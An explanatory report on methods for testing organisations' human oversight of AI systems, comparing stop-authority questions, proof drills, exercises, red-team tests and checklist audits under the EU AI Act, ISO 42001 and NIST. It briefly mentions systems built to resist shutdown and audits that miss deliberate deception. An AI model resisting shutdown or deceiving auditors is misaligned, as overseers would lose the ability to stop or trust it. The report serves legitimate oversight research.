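# Single questions, exercises and checklist audits as tests of an organisation's AI oversight

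## What does it mean to test an organisation's AI oversight?

Organisations use AI systems to sort complaints, screen job applicants, flag fraud and read medical scans. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require people to oversee the riskier systems, and organisations usually respond with policies, committees and logs. Testing an organisation's AI oversight means finding out whether those arrangements would work when a system fails. The assessor may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or the organisation's own board.

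In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), technology governance specialist Kostakis Bouzoukas describes a hypothetical firm that uses an AI tool to route and rank customer complaints. The tool marks a complaint about safety as low priority. During a later inquiry, a reviewer asks why, what information the tool relied on, who checked its output and what changed afterwards. The firm can hand over an ethics statement and a governance chart, but it has no timestamped record linking the complaint, the tool's output, any human review and the final routing. The firm's position would be worse still if nobody in the room could say who may switch the tool off, a question Bouzoukas does not include.

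### Four abilities, on paper and in practice

This firm lacks oversight capacity, which is the ability to notice that an AI system is going wrong, decide what to do, stop or correct the system, and reconstruct what happened. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reviewed the literatures on management and AI and found that writers use the word "oversight" inconsistently, so the term needs a definition. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The first three parts of the definition condense that loop. The fourth, reconstruction, comes afterwards, when someone outside the loop wants to know what happened.

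Any of the four can exist only on paper. In the case of noticing, a firm can own a dashboard that nobody reads, or appoint a reviewer who has forty seconds for each case. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a series of steps in which the relevant information has to reach the overseer, who has to pick out the warning sign and then interpret it correctly. An assessor reading documents can confirm that the information arrives but can learn very little about the other two steps. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally in charge but has no practical capacity for independent judgment.

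Failures in deciding are harder to notice. The governance chart may give the decision to a committee that meets monthly, leaving nobody to make it when the tool goes wrong between meetings. There may be a switch to stop the tool, but nobody dares to use it because the staff who once sorted complaints by hand have left. A firm can also keep plentiful logs and still be unable to reconstruct a decision, if the complaints database and the AI tool number their cases differently, or if the supplier has replaced the model and nobody recorded which version was running.

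ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security specialists. Twenty per cent did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisation, and 20 per cent did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly they could halt a system in a security incident, while 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour. Only 43 per cent had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. The full results, in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 38 per cent had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Only 12 per cent, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, reported that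 their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

Respondents reported only what they knew themselves, so the 56 per cent probably overstates how many organisations don't know their halting time. A privacy officer may not know it when an engineer in the same organisation does. The 32 per cent is also doubtful. Only 12 per cent reported a regularly tested process, so most of the people who believed the one-hour figure had no regular test to support it.

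### The person watching and the organisation around that person

Much of the research on human oversight concerns the individual who oversees the system. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this person needs causal power (the means to change or stop what the system does), epistemic access (enough understanding to know when to act) and self-control. An organisation can have one reviewer who meets all these conditions and still have poor oversight.

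Gaube and colleagues separate three layers of oversight, with the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. In real time, a radiologist corrects a wrong report for one patient. At the systemic level, other people watch results across many patients and may have the tool retrained. At the compliance level, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. If the tool does badly on one type of scanner and a radiologist corrects every error, that radiologist's patients are safe. But if nobody counts the corrections, the hospital never learns about the problem, and the tool keeps making the same errors on nights when a less careful colleague is on duty.

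Reviewers cannot see some failures at all. Erpenbach (2026), who studies governance, advises boards to ask what a system is now doing and who now relies on it, as well as whether staff followed the policies. A firm might approve a tool for sorting billing queries and, two software updates later, find it ranking reports of injuries. Every reviewer may still be following the approved procedure, even though it was written for a job the tool no longer does.

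The distinction limits what an assessor can learn from the most rigorous tests available. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) proposes studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. An assessor could learn a good deal about the reviewer at the complaint firm from such a study, but not whether anyone could get the tool switched off on a Saturday.

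### Four ways to find out

An assessor can test a whole organisation in four main ways. A checklist audit scores the organisation against a long list of required items, mostly from documents and interviews. Langer and colleagues give examples of items such a list might include for human oversight, such as that the overseer has had adequate training and that "there is a stop button". A single-question probe uses one question or request, chosen because an organisation without real oversight should find it hard to answer well. It can be a self-report question, answered in words ("who can stop this system?"), or a demonstration request, answered by doing something, such as stopping the system or producing the record of one decision. Bouzoukas's proof drill, a timed reconstruction of one recent case, is a demonstration request.

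In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through their response to an invented incident as it unfolds. The *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* from NIST, the US standards agency, specifies that participants only discuss their response and deploy no equipment. An unannounced test examines working controls without telling the people who operate them when it will happen. In a red-team exercise, which can be unannounced, an authorised team plays the adversary to see whether defences detect the attack and respond. The EU requires some financial firms to undergo long exercises of this sort, under rules set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The defending team learns of the exercise only when the active phase ends, according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA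 Is Now in Effect*, and the security firm Blaze says that phase lasts 12 weeks or more.

Certification to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is the nearest guide to how long an audit takes. Its opening stage, on design and documents, takes one or two days, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The yearly follow-up audits take two to five days or more, a third as long as the initial review, according to the Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. This implies that the initial review takes six to fifteen days or more.

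| Method | Evidence collected | Notice given | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-question probe | Words (self-report question); action or a record (demonstration request) | Little or none | Minutes for an answer; up to 72 hours for a case record, as a starting point |
| Tabletop exercise | Discussion | Weeks; NIST advises planning at least a month ahead | Two to eight hours |
| Unannounced test | Action | None for the operators; a few insiders know | Minutes for one control; 12 weeks or more for a red-team exercise in EU finance |
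| Checklist audit | Documents and interviews | Scheduled, often yearly | Days to weeks |

Financial auditors have long ranked evidence of these kinds. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, ranks inquiry (asking people) lowest, followed by observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control. Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. Under the standard, auditors test whether a control is designed to work if competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed, and separately whether they do carry it out that way. The complaint firm's governance chart is, at best, evidence about how its controls were designed.

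The ranking applies only imperfectly to AI. A control over invoices may run every day and leave records, so an auditor can inspect a sample of past cases. An emergency stop for an AI system may never have been used, so the auditor can inspect only the written procedure, which is much weaker evidence than a record of its use. Tabletop exercises also have no obvious place in the ranking. They consist of talk, but participants speak in front of colleagues who can contradict them, which probably makes the result better evidence than a private interview.

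### What makes a test a good one

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose two assessors visit the complaint firm in the same week. One asks the head of operations who can stop the tool, hears "I can", and passes the firm. The other asks the compliance officer, hears that it is a matter for the committee, and fails the firm, though nothing about it has changed. The result of a single question put to one person can depend on who happens to answer. A long checklist may average out some of this variation.

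Predictive validity is how well a measure taken now forecasts a later outcome. If assessors graded a hundred firms this year, and the firms with high grades caught their failing systems sooner over the next two years, the grading would have predictive validity. A measure can be reliable without it. Two assessors counting the pages of a firm's AI policy would get the same number, but that number might not forecast any later outcome.

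Tests also make two sorts of error. False assurance is a passing result for an organisation whose controls would fail in an incident. For example, an auditor ticks off the stop button, but when the tool goes wrong, the button turns off only the display and the routing continues. This error harms customers. A false alarm is a failing result for an organisation whose controls would have worked. The assessor might have asked a new employee who couldn't answer, although the night engineer had already halted the tool twice that year. The firm then spends money on unnecessary repairs, and after a few false alarms managers stop taking the test seriously. How far one result should change an assessor's mind depends on how often the method makes each error. Statisticians express this relationship as a likelihood ratio.

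### Why serious incidents cannot settle the matter

The direct way to validate a method of testing oversight is to grade many organisations with it and then count the harm that follows. That would fit the definition in Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But this is difficult because serious incidents are rare.

In an invented example, 200 firms undergo a good audit and half of them pass. On average, 1 in 100 of the firms that passed has a serious AI incident each year, against 2 in 100 of those that failed. With so few incidents, chance can easily hide the difference. In about two years out of five, the firms that passed would have at least as many incidents as the firms that failed. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, researchers would have to follow roughly 2,300 firms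 in each group for a year. By then, many of those firms would have replaced the systems the auditors examined.

Reporting also makes organisations harder to compare. An organisation that is good at noticing failures will record more of them, and one that notices none can have a clean record. Ranking organisations by their number of reported incidents could therefore place those with worse oversight above those with better oversight.

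Researchers in other fields have dealt with the shortage by counting more frequent events. They use injury claims in workplace safety, unplanned reactor shutdowns in nuclear power and hospital deaths in medicine. These substitutes can mislead. Injury claims are mostly for strains and falls, which may have little to do with the causes of an explosion. A reactor shutdown can mean that the plant was badly run or that a protective system worked. Hospital deaths depend heavily on how ill the patients were on arrival. AI oversight has no established substitute yet, though the share of planted errors that staff catch, or the time they take to halt a system, would be reasonable candidates. Almost no study has tested any of the four methods on AI oversight itself, so most of the evidence comes from these older fields and from security testing and financial audit. That evidence is stronger the more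 closely the outcome measured resembles an AI system failing.

### Two things called a checklist

The well-known record of checklists in aviation and surgery is less relevant to checklist audits than it seems, because the same word covers different tools. *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* notes that researchers use the term for both memory aids and tools of evaluation. The same review traces the spread of checklists to a 1935 aircraft accident that killed two expert pilots. Nobody had released the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still on the ground. Boeing then wrote lists so that crews would not forget such steps.

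A pilot's list is a task checklist, which people use while they do the work. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes two modes. In read-do, the team reads each step and performs it. In do-confirm, the team acts from memory and then checks that it has missed nothing. *The use of checklists in the intensive care unit* reports that such aids improve teamwork and patient outcomes. Studies of this kind test whether teams perform better with the list than without it. To validate an audit checklist, researchers would have to test whether organisations that score well on it later perform better than those that score badly, which surgical trials cannot show.

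The task checklist most like an audit is the kind used to intercept errors, which *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* distinguishes from the kind that guides a process. For example, a colleague checks a radiation treatment plan before delivery, and the check works best without the person who drew up the plan. But that colleague has the actual plan and can still stop the treatment, whereas an AI auditor usually arrives months after the decisions in question. At the complaint firm, a card beside the duty engineer's screen with the steps for halting the tool would be a task checklist, and the hospital evidence gives some reason to think it would help. An auditor would tick the item "a shutdown procedure exists" even if the card was kept in a drawer and never used.

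## Which single questions have been proposed, and what do they reveal?

An assessor who wants to know whether an organisation would ever use its shutdown procedure could start by asking who would carry it out. Joseph Wallace, who runs AI and data governance at the software company Adobe, proposes a question of this kind in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (2026). The other well-developed proposal, Bouzoukas's proof drill, is a request for the record of one decision. Both men are practitioners, and neither offers data on whether organisations that do well on his test handle failures better. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from short questionnaires in fields such as workplace safety.

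### Who has the authority to stop it?

Wallace asks who has the authority to stop an AI model when it does something it shouldn't. Naming the person who gets notified or writes the incident report does not count as an answer. Wallace then asks whether that person knows it is their job, and whether they have the standing to do it when it conflicts with a colleague's plans. Wallace says that in most companies this person either doesn't exist or is a "paper tiger". Ethics officers and governance councils can flag, recommend and escalate, but the power to stop a model usually sits with an executive whose job is to ship products and hit revenue targets. Registries and dashboards let people see a problem without giving anyone the power to act on it.

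An organisation can fail on any of these points separately. At the complaint firm, the governance chart might not give anyone the power to stop the tool. It might give that power to the head of operations, who has never read the chart and doesn't know. Or the head of operations might know, but expect the sales director to have the tool running again within hours.

An escalator accident shows that the authority to stop even a very simple machine is not enough when nobody treats using it as their job. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and this one was clearly marked. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

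To address the problem of standing, Adobe separates governance from the teams that ship AI products. Every AI system has a named owner, and a central steering committee reports to the trust and security organisation, so the people who can reject a system don't work for those who benefit from its release. This is plausible, but Wallace gives no example of the arrangement stopping a model and no figures for the claim about most companies.

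### What the ISACA poll measured

The closest thing to data on the stop question is ISACA's poll, in which 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system. Another question found that 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down, while 12 per cent had a process that was regularly tested. The remaining respondents, about half, presumably either had a process without regular tests or knew that they had none. The results for Europe were similar, with 59 per cent of 681 respondents not knowing how quickly they could halt a system (ISACA, 2026).

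ISACA did not ask anyone to halt a system, so its poll cannot show how many systems would have stopped. Tamim Ahmed, writing for ISACA, argues that what matters is whether people can carry out a control under time pressure, which a survey cannot test.

ISACA also asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. Twenty-eight per cent of respondents named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information or technology officer and 13 per cent the chief information security officer. Because the respondents work for many different organisations, their answers cannot show confusion inside any one of them. One firm may clearly give the responsibility to its board and another to its security chief. To find confusion, an assessor has to question several people in the same organisation.

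### Five people, asked separately

Suppose an assessor visits the complaint firm and asks five people, separately and without warning, "The routing tool has started marking injury reports as low priority. Who can stop it tonight, and how?"

| Person | Answer |
|---|---|
| Head of operations | "I can", by phoning the engineers |
| Compliance officer | The AI committee, which next meets in two weeks |
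| Product manager | The product manager, by restoring last month's version |
| Night-duty engineer | The engineer could switch it off from the console, but would want the product manager's approval first |
| Complaints shift supervisor | Doesn't know |

Some of this disagreement is harmless. The head of operations and the product manager may both have the authority to stop the tool, and two people who can do so are better than one. AB magazine's *AI buck stops with boards* argues that if several people claim shared accountability, nobody is accountable. That seems too strong where each of them can act alone, so the assessor should ask each one whether they would need permission. The compliance officer's answer does conflict with the managers' answers, because if the committee has to approve a shutdown, neither manager can order one tonight.

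The engineer's answer probably matters most, because the engineer is the only one of the five who will be at the controls. The engineer could stop the tool but would wait for approval from someone who is asleep. The firm has an answer on paper to Wallace's question about authority, but in practice the engineer lacks the standing to act alone. The product manager's method also needs checking, since restoring last month's version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

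How much a "don't know" matters depends on who gives it. The shift supervisor will probably be the first to see the misrouted reports, and could lose hours finding out whom to call. It would matter much less if the head of operations didn't know which command to type. "I don't know, but I'd ring the duty desk" is a good answer from the supervisor, provided the duty desk knows. If none of the five could answer, the most likely explanation would be that nobody had arranged a way to stop the tool, though the assessor should first check whether the supplier controls the switch.

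If all five had named the duty engineer, the assessor could be somewhat more confident. But people can agree because they all read the same memo last week, or agree on something that won't work, such as a supplier's helpline that closes at six. Answers are more reassuring when each person knows their own part: the supervisor has the number to ring, the engineer has the command, and the head of operations can say where complaints will go while the tool is off. How much confidence even these answers justify depends on how often firms with poor oversight would give them too.

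So far the assessor has only self-reported answers. The assessor could then ask the engineer to open the console and show that the night-duty account has permission to stop the tool. The demonstration takes a few minutes and doesn't interrupt the service.

### One decision, rebuilt from records

The proof drill that Bouzoukas describes in The Regulatory Review is a larger demonstration request. A team from several departments takes one recent case and assembles a file that an independent reviewer can follow from end to end. The file has four required parts:

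- An audit trail of what happened. At the complaint firm, this would be the complaint as it arrived, the tool's output, the action the firm took and any edits by staff, all with timestamps.
- A record of the system in force at the time, including the model or build, the instructions and key settings that governed it, and the approval for any material change.
- A "chain of reliance", meaning the inputs that materially shaped the outcome and where they came from. If the tool ranked the complaint low because a database wrongly listed the product as withdrawn, the reviewer should be able to see that.
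- A record of accountability and learning, with the named owner for review and escalation, the checks that took place, a snapshot of monitoring from the period, and the reasons and approval for any material changes afterwards.

Bouzoukas limits the drill so that it doesn't grow into another documentation programme. It covers only cases where the routing, the priority or another consequential step would have been different without the model's output. The team may redact sensitive data or restrict access to it, as long as the reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. He suggests a 72-hour window as a starting point for some workflows, and says it should vary with risk and context.

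Bouzoukas thinks a firm that cannot produce the file in time has shown a control gap. Someone should then take charge of fixing it, and the firm should repeat the drill. He does not treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing, which is sensible because a clerk may have handled the complaint correctly and kept no note. Punishing every missing file would also give staff a reason to invent one. A firm can also keep a complete record of a bad decision, and it could pass the drill with nobody on duty who is able to stop the tool.

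Inspectors in other fields already follow single cases. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, traces the care of individual patients through the whole organisation. According to its *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet*, this lets surveyors find problems both within a process and at the points where processes meet. In 2009, the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, reported that it had tried to trace 40 food products it had bought and could follow only 5 through every stage of the supply chain back to the farm or the border. The food case closely parallels AI, because a firm that rents its model from a supplier also depends on another company's records. Both precedents suggest that following one case can expose broken links, but neither shows that organisations which pass have fewer accidents.

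Research also supports the drill's aim, though not the drill itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an AI agent decided and did. An agent carries out long chains of actions, so its file would have to include the tools it used and the plans it rejected. Solozobov's design for a decision record, summarised in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), overlaps heavily with Bouzoukas's file, but also calls for evidence that the human reviewer judged independently and for cryptographic protection of the record. This protection would be a useful addition to the drill, because 72 hours is long enough for a team to write a convincing record after the fact.

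### What makes a probe diagnostic

The proof drill is a demanding test because several parts of the organisation have to work at once. Complaints staff have to find the case, engineers have to know which version was running, the reviewer must have left a record, and a manager must have approved the last change. If any of them has failed, the file will be incomplete, and a prepared statement about responsible AI can't supply the missing evidence. The assessor can also check the file against other records, for instance by comparing its timestamps with the server's. "Who is in charge of AI risk?" lacks these advantages because one person can answer it from an organisation chart, and the assessor has only the chart to check the answer against.

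A self-report question can gain some of the same strength if the assessor is strict about what counts as an answer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls on AI laboratories, and the companies that use their systems, to say publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system. An answer would count only if it contained a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge) and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never used or tested a stop in this way could say so instead, which the authors would prefer to a description of a process. They want to require answers that a communications team couldn't write. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the demand for it.

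Self-report questions are still useful because an assessor can ask anybody one in a minute, at no risk to the service, and a bad answer is informative. Demonstration requests take more effort, and stopping a live system to meet one can cause harm. But demonstration requests are much harder to pass by talking well.

### The brown M&Ms

Management writers often cite an earlier test. In the early 1980s, the American rock band Van Halen's contract required concert venues to provide a bowl of M&Ms with all the brown ones removed. The singer, David Lee Roth, explained in a 1997 autobiography that this was a safety test. The band travelled with nine lorries of equipment instead of the usual three, and some venues had floors or girders too weak for the load. A brown M&M backstage meant that the venue hadn't read the contract, so the crew had to check the whole production. Roth gave the example of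 a university in Pueblo, Colorado, where he found brown M&Ms and the staging then sank through the arena floor. Snopes accepts his explanation in *Did Van Halen's Concert Contract Require the Removal of Brown M&Ms?* (2001).

Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Van Halen Demand Concert Venues Remove Brown M&M's* gives good reasons to doubt that the clause tested whether venues had read the contract, and concludes that it was marketing. Newspapers had made the clause famous by 1980, so a venue could remove the brown M&Ms without reading the contract. The person who filled the bowl was also unlikely to be the electrician. And the band expected to get the bowl, which a test of attention doesn't require. When the rock group Kansas asked venues for double-scoop tutti-frutti ice cream cones in 1985, a venue passed by mentioning the request. Roth also remembered the M&Ms clause as being among the technical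 articles, but the 1982 contract that Snopes reproduces has it under "Munchies".

Even if Roth's account is right, the comparison with AI oversight is limited. The colour of the sweets was at best an indirect sign of whether the floor would hold, and one careful caterer could produce a pass. The proof drill requires the organisation to do what the assessor cares about. Advance knowledge also has a different effect. A venue that heard about the clause ended up with only a bowl of sorted sweets, while a firm that expects to be asked who can stop its tool might appoint someone, although it might also just rehearse an answer. In both cases, a failure leads to further work. When Roth found a brown M&M, the crew had to check the whole production. After a missing file, Bouzoukas asks only that the firm fix the gap and repeat the drill.

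### A name without a switch

A firm can answer Wallace's question truthfully and still be unable to stop its system. Perez examined some 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Two language models from rival companies coded each incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set beforehand. In 972 incidents, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, someone could have used an existing means of stopping it but didn't. In 506, the means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or compel their use. In the remaining 126, the technology to stop the system was missing.

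Missing authority is the largest group, but this supports Wallace less strongly than it first appears to, because Perez often means the authority of a court or regulator rather than a manager's power to switch off the firm's own tool. Perez also enlarged the group by counting deepfakes and similar content on platforms as gaps in authority. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents, and Perez resolved the rest.

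The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Perez found 35 incidents in which such a system could have had a stop but did not, and in 30 of them the missing element was technical. Half of those 30 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents, so the numbers are a weak basis for predictions about office software. They do show how an assessor could get a confident and accurate answer that is useless because the named person exists and knows the job but has no working switch. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a named person cannot stop what they cannot see or shut down a system built to resist shutdown.

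Other practitioners have proposed questions about different failures. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji argues that the real question for banks is whether they would know when to stop a model, and that most of those deploying AI have not defined what abnormal behaviour would look like. *The AI governance question every board is avoiding* recommends asking which decisions AI output influences and who catches the errors. Ivey Business School's *In the AI Race, the Best Brakes Win* (2026) suggests that boards ask how quickly they could recover if a system silently failed today. The time available might be milliseconds for a live chatbot and weeks for a strategic report.

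The complaint firm could do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Its engineer might be able to halt the tool in a minute, but the buried injury reports might go unnoticed for a month. Or the shift supervisor might spot the problem within the hour and the engineer might stop the tool at once, but the firm might then find that it no longer employs anyone who can sort complaints by hand.

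## What do AI governance checklists cover, and what is the case for them?

Long checklists are meant to cover everything, because a firm may answer one question well and the next one badly. Three of the main sources for their items are the EU's AI Act, which creates legal duties; ISO/IEC 42001, which certifiers use to audit companies; and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary.

### What the three documents contain

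Article 14 of the AI Act, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit. The complaint firm's tool would probably fall outside the category, though the firm could adopt the requirements voluntarily. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

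- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state"

Article 14 mainly covers the system's design. Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. So Wallace's question about who has the authority to stop a model has a counterpart in the law.

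ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole. Its annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as policies, data and suppliers. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, base one of their oversight checks on these controls. The assessor checks that the organisation has defined and documented how it oversees the AI it deploys. The complaint firm's governance chart might be enough to pass this check.

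The NIST framework groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One item under "manage" is close to the stop question. It calls for mechanisms to switch off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and for people to have responsibility for doing so and understand it. To check that understanding, an assessor would have to talk to the people responsible, including the night-duty engineer.

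### The stop button, from law to evidence

An audit item can leave out part of the legal requirement it is based on. The sample item in Langer and colleagues includes the stop button and the overseer's ability to intervene, but not the "safe state" in Article 14. Suppose an employer halts a CV-sorting tool halfway through a batch of 500 applications, when it may already have sent 200 rejections. To reach a safe state, the employer would need some way to hold back the remaining letters and pass the applications to a person.

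Buscemi and colleagues turn Article 14 into seven checks. In the check closest to the stop button, the assessor confirms that a human operator can take control of the system at any time, which is better than confirming that a button exists. But they classify all seven checks as "controls", which provide assurance through processes such as governance and documentation, rather than "tests", which examine how a system behaves. For the Act's robustness requirements, they classify five of the seven checks as tests, including stress testing and red teaming. Assessors could also test an override by using it. None of the seven Article 14 checks mentions automation bias, although the article does. Buscemi and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive.

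An auditor of the CV-sorting tool might accept several kinds of evidence for the stop button:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Page from the supplier's manual | The supplier designed a stop function | Whether the employer's version has it |
| Screenshot of the button | The overseer can see the function | Whether pressing it stops the rejection letters |
| List of account permissions | Certain people are able to press it | Whether they know this, and whether any of them is on duty |
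| Training record | The overseer attended a course | Whether the overseer could stop the tool under pressure |
| Log of a practice stop | The function worked on that date, and how long it took | Whether it still works after later updates, and whether anyone would decide to use it |

A lenient auditor could tick the sample item based on the manual page alone. Unless the checklist specifies a practice stop, the employer has little reason to run one.

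### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

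The law presumes that a system which conforms to the standards complies with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what evidence an auditor accepts. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

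Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without complying with Article 14. Nobody can yet know whether companies that comply with the article oversee their systems better than those that don't.

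### Cheap lists and expensive tests

Langer and colleagues expect methods of checking compliance with Article 14 to range from simple checklists to experiments on real overseers. Their position paper presents no new data.

Checklists are cheap and auditors already know how to use them, but an item can be much weaker than the requirement behind it. Under Article 14, overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias. The sample item requires only that the overseer "has been made aware" of it, which one slide in an induction course would satisfy. Adding more items doesn't solve the problem, because a list could go on to specify the overseer's skills, the longest permissible shift and so on without end. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the audit. Langer and colleagues also worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a firm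 can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

Experiments provide direct evidence of whether overseers catch errors, but they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from one setting may not hold in another, and firm conclusions often take several studies. It is unclear whether an organisation should test again after each software update or change of staff. A bank with 20 high-risk systems, each updated four times a year, would need 80 studies a year if it retested after every update.

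Langer and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, running an experiment only when the checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money but miss the most worrying firms. A firm with excellent documents but no ability to act on them would clearly pass the checklist, so nobody would test it.

### A template without boxes to tick

The framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues includes a template that falls between a checklist and an experiment. Four entries describe the task, covering the job itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. Another eight cover the oversight's purpose, technology, personnel and organisation, and how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. Users of the template complete these eight for each relevant layer of oversight, so a template covering real-time, systemic and compliance oversight has 28 entries.

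The user has to fill in the entries with descriptions, not just ticks. Under personnel, the user has to describe what authority the overseers have, such as the ability to halt the system. Under technology, the user has to explain how the monitoring tools could fail, for example by showing data too late. An assessor can then compare these descriptions with what staff say and do.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. An auditor using a yes/no item such as "a person is responsible for oversight" could easily miss this problem, because the answer would be yes. But the trials are weak evidence, because the template's developers ran them and didn't compare it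 with an ordinary checklist or measure whether oversight improved. A firm could also fill in all 28 entries with arrangements that nobody follows.

### Audits of frontier developers

Many of the companies that build the most capable models have published safety frameworks, which are their own policies for managing severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent outsider assess whether a company follows its framework, and reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews. A company that promises very little can pass a compliance review easily. The paper distinguishes these reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks.

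The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) makes a more ambitious proposal. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit to campaign for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should have deep access to confidential information and assess the company as a whole.

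Their main reason is "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. An auditor might approve the public chatbot without seeing an internal tool that has much wider permissions. The approval may also go out of date within days if an engineer relaxes a filter. Safe components can become dangerous when combined, and a company may protect its public service well while leaving the model itself easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is riskiest. At the complaint firm, the ethics statement and the governance chart are the most legible.

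Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, and its evidence about the organisation comes mainly from written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. At the second level, auditors spend months at the company reading escalation logs, repeating a sample of its safety evaluations, and interviewing people in several departments to compare how staff make decisions with what the policy says. An auditor would be much more likely to find the hesitant night engineer at this level. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but say that audits at either of these levels are less likely to detect deliberate deception than honest mistakes. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also fear that frontier auditing could turn into a "checkbox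 exercise", and propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards.

### Scoring companies from outside

Outsiders can also compare companies without their cooperation. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

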